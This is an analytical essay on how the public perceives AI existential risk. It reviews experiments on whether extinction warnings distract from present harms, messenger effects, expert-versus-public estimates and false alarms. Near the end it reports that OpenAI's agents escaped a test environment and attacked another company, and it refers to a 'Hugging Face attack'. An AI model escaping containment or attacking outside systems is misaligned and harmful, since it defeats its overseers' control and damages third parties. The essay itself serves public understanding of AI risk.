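*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, recommends putting less emphasis on catastrophe and more on harms closer to people's lives, such as harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. It argues that this approach would create the conditions for regulation. Opposition to data centres illustrates why it might work. Common Dreams reports that solid majorities of voters in all parties object to having one built near them, and the issue dominated the 2026 campaign. A resident knows where the building would go, who can refuse permission and which official to vote against, while nobody has comparable information about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

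But legislators pass many laws on subjects that hardly any voter would put in their top two, usually because the laws have broad support and an organised group asks for them. With 86% in favour of independent safety standards and 9% against, politicians have little reason to fear that voters would punish them for acting. They also have little reason to fear punishment for doing nothing, so the companies and campaign groups that lobby them have more influence over the outcome.

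## Whether hype distorts public understanding

Hype distorts public understanding when it moves people's beliefs further from what the best evidence supports. Growing worry about AI may be justified, so it is not in itself a distortion. Experiments suggest that warnings about extinction make people somewhat more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. The public tends to think extinction is more likely than AI researchers do, but expects slower progress than staff at a leading AI company do. People could therefore be overestimating the danger, underestimating the technology, or both.

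### Five ways to get AI wrong

People can overestimate today's AI, as when a user trusts a chatbot's legal citations because they are well written, but they can also underestimate it. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement to explain why, and one wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was much less capable than the leading language models of the time, so it was a poor guide to how close the danger was.

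Others had the wrong kind of danger in mind. A few thought AI was harmless because it had no emotions or no body, although a program can break into a computer without either. About 9% of those who disagreed mentioned human control, and one of them inferred that companies have complete control of their systems because they can filter out illegal or sexual content. These misunderstandings made people less worried, whereas complaints about hype are usually about misunderstandings that frighten people.

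People can also mistake one side of a dispute for expert consensus, or think so much about a possible catastrophe that they forget the people AI is hurting now.

A lawyer can check whether a chatbot invented a case, but nobody can directly check the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI, because the true probability is unknown. Researchers usually compare them with experts' estimates instead. But experts can be wrong, and they disagree so widely that a person's estimate can be far from the expert average and still be close to those of many experts.

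### What the distraction claim assumes

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in 2022 already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing problems.

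*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. In one version, this talk attracts hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. The paper gives reasons to doubt both steps. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the worry about extinction. Companies still talk about immediate harms, because those harms can damage their brands.

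The claim can also be about individual readers or about institutions. Someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone may care less about a biased hiring algorithm. A parliament may hold hearings on extinction instead of hearings on hiring algorithms. Either could happen without the other, and so far researchers have run good experiments only on readers.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

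Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

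The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. "Significant" means that the result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | Not measured | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31 |
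| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | Not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale while the rest stay the same. So the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but not dramatically. If anything, readers became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms.

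The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction for multiple tests, the fall narrowly missed significance, and in the larger June study the rating rose slightly. The June results don't rule out a small fall, but one of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

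Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Hoes called warnings about extinction "sci-fi doom" in a tweet quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, so she doesn't seem to have been trying to defend them.

An experiment on AI's energy use also suggests that one worry about AI can increase another. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some Americans a short text about how much energy AI uses. Those readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and also about its effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on a scale from −100 to 100. They seem to have generalised from a present harm.

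### What Hoes and Gilardi did not test

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away. Someone who follows the news might read hundreds of such headlines over several years, and the effects could build up, or the reader could get used to them. All the participants came from Prolific, so they may not be typical of the public.

The main results are ratings, and people can rate every danger highly, but front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. If a committee with ten days for AI hearings spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, unless its new interest in AI leads it to hold more hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.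 It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That is more accurate than the paper's title, which flatly says that existential risk narratives do not distract. Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting hearings, grants and enforcement actions on present harms before and after the extinction statement. ChatGPT's popularity would complicate the comparison, because it probably increased attention to every kind of AI risk.

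### Do warnings change people's minds?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are much more informative than most others on AI warnings because they had a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys by Alexia Georgiadis. In each, 50 Americans or Dutch people read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. The videos included Elon Musk's warnings and a CNN item about Stephen Hawking. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

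These surveys had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without the article or video. Participants could also easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. The study counted people as more aware if their estimate rose but treated a fall as no effect, so even random answers would seem to show increased awareness. Georgiadis didn't test how long the change lasted, and the organisation she worked for wants the public to worry more about this risk.

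In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, then gave another estimate. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the arguments about danger, which shows why a control group matters, though it raised their estimates less than most of the others did.

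In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. That round had only 40 people, and AI Impacts calls the whole project "small and scrappy". But people usually hear warnings about AI alongside objections to them, so experiments that present only one side probably overstate the effect of a warning in a real debate.

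Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces even larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. That is almost four times the share who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll. The material may have been more persuasive, but it is also easier to tell a researcher you are more concerned than to raise an estimate you have already given.

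Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

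These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they already thought the danger was enormous. One of the book's authors had just tried to persuade them that evening. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which makes a high answer more reasonable. Only 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys.

Of the 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have been learning something the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weak points in the argument. Ten experts are too few to show which explanation is better.

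*From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a 2025 test of which AI warnings people would act on. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and had them pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives.

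This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them changed anyone's beliefs. A message about extinction could rank last and still make people more worried. Wording also affects the results, because each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme. Still, if talk of extinction easily crowded out other concerns, we would not expect it to lose so consistently to messages about jobs and children.

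### Does it matter who gives the warning?

To test whether the source of a warning affects how people respond to it, researchers could show them the same warning about extinction and randomly attribute it to a chief executive, a professor or an employee who had just resigned. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. This is a serious gap, because much of the argument about hype concerns the people who give the warnings.

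The closest randomised experiment is the one on AI and energy. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a journalist and tested them on 2,142 Americans. On the scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effects by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. They found a clear difference between the messengers on only one of many outcomes, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI. But neither messenger had much to gain, whereas AI companies are mainly suspected of profiting from their warnings. Electricity use is also much easier to measure than the risk of extinction.

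Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests of two arguments for worrying about an AI catastrophe. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. In July 2026, the company's focus groups heard that they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

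That result suggests that an incident persuades people better than a famous name, but Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and it also changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber. In the second version, it also openly compares its scripts with science fiction, which may have made listeners less defensive. Its summary gives no effect sizes.

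Expert opinion was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts poll at raising people's estimates of extinction risk. One reader suggested that this may be because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%. Someone who had said 24% could reasonably lower their estimate after reading the argument. If so, accurate information about expert opinion can make people less afraid, even when campaigners present it as a reason for alarm.

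### The public and AI researchers

The best-known figures for expert opinion come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts. The 1,321 researchers who answered one version of its question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

A few high answers can produce a gap like this. Suppose ten researchers put the chance at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.2%, because the last two answers make up almost three-quarters of the total. Without those two, the mean would be about 5%. Reporting that the average researcher sees a 16% chance would mislead most readers, because eight of the ten gave a lower figure. But some researchers are extremely worried, and a headline with only the median would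 hide that.

The median member of the public gives a figure two to three times as high as researchers do, about 15% in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll and 11% in the AI Impacts poll. However, the questions differed, and many people answering a poll have never thought about the probability before. AI Impacts got substantially lower answers when people chose from ranges that included "less than 1%" than when they typed a number or used a slider. Some of the gap between the public and researchers may therefore come from how pollsters ask, rather than from hype.

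The researchers' figures may be skewed too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell objected that the 2023 survey drew on leading technical conferences but left out those devoted to AI ethics. Attendees of ethics conferences may worry less about extinction and more about present harms.

A newer survey described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. More were most worried about malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). RAI UK presents this as a correction to media hype and answers the question in its title by saying that researchers aren't concerned. That goes too far, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction might still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The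 results are good evidence that researchers don't agree that extinction is the main problem, but not that they dismiss the risk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps the people who read about safety are those who were already worried.

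More facts about today's systems might not settle the disagreement about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show. It compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the state of the technology, but not about how fast it would improve or whether people could recover from its failures.

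Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the language models often had to infer steps that speakers had left out. But the finding helps to explain how someone can be well informed about AI and still hold almost any view on extinction. Some experts put the chance at 1% and others at 30%, so a person who gives either figure has a distorted picture only if they think experts generally agree with them. Pollsters could measure this by asking people to guess the median AI researcher's answer, then comparing the guesses with the survey results.

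### Company insiders and everyone else

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared its staff's views on AI with those of American adults. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern among podcast guests, who agreed about the present but disagreed about the future. If Anthropic's staff are good judges of today's AI, the pattern also counts against the idea that hype has given most people a wildly inflated view of it.

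The staff may be right about the future because they have seen unreleased models and know how fast the models are improving. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company like Anthropic, and those who stay own shares that would be worth more if they are right. The company published the comparison about a month before it sold shares to the public, when a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries was useful publicity. Both groups answered in August. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the public's expectations may have risen since.

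If the staff are right, the public's biggest mistake is to underestimate how soon AI will change things. That mistake would matter for present harms as well as extinction. For example, someone choosing a career in 2026 could lose a lot by assuming AI will stay about as capable as it is now.

### False alarms and warnings that come true

One person who disagreed with the extinction statement remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and added, "here we are 39 years later". Of the harms of hype, this kind of dismissal should worry people who fear AI the most. If exaggerated warnings lead the public to ignore the subject, an accurate warning may come too late to help.

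Researchers don't seem to have tested whether failed predictions about AI reduce trust in later ones. Weather forecasting provides better evidence. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, presumably because people there had become less willing to take shelter. So far, there is little sign that people are discounting warnings about AI in the same way. Americans as a whole were more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2024, after further warnings.

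People soon learn whether a tornado warning was right, because it covers a particular place and a few hours. Most warnings about AI have no deadline, and those that do are often about probabilities. Suppose a listener thinks that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and a sceptic's estimate of 1% are equally likely to be right. Humanity's survival to 2036 would have a 90% chance under Hubinger's estimate and a 99% chance under the sceptic's, so if humanity does survive, the listener should lower the chance that Hubinger was right only from 50% to about 48%. Many people would probably call his warning a false alarm anyway.

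Warnings about what a particular model can do are easier to judge, and their record is mixed. OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone who concluded from this that companies always exaggerate would have badly underestimated Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, which found the attack on HAWK that led its designers to withdraw the scheme.

Some predictions about AI have also been too cautious. Kestin and Soares note that AI became capable of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. The Navier–Stokes result went much further, because no human had solved that problem.

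*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) criticised two prominent forecasts of catastrophe, *AI 2027* and the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It traced both to the same chain of events, in which AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethal goals. Less than a year later, Amodei had reported that AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. These events make the early steps of the chain more plausible, though they don't show that the whole chain will happen. A sceptic now has to explain why the process would stop before it became catastrophic.

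Most of the people in Engagious' August focus groups first heard of the Hugging Face attack from the researchers, and many were horrified. Conservatives in the July groups had not found an AI catastrophe plausible when the main argument was that three executives had warned of one.
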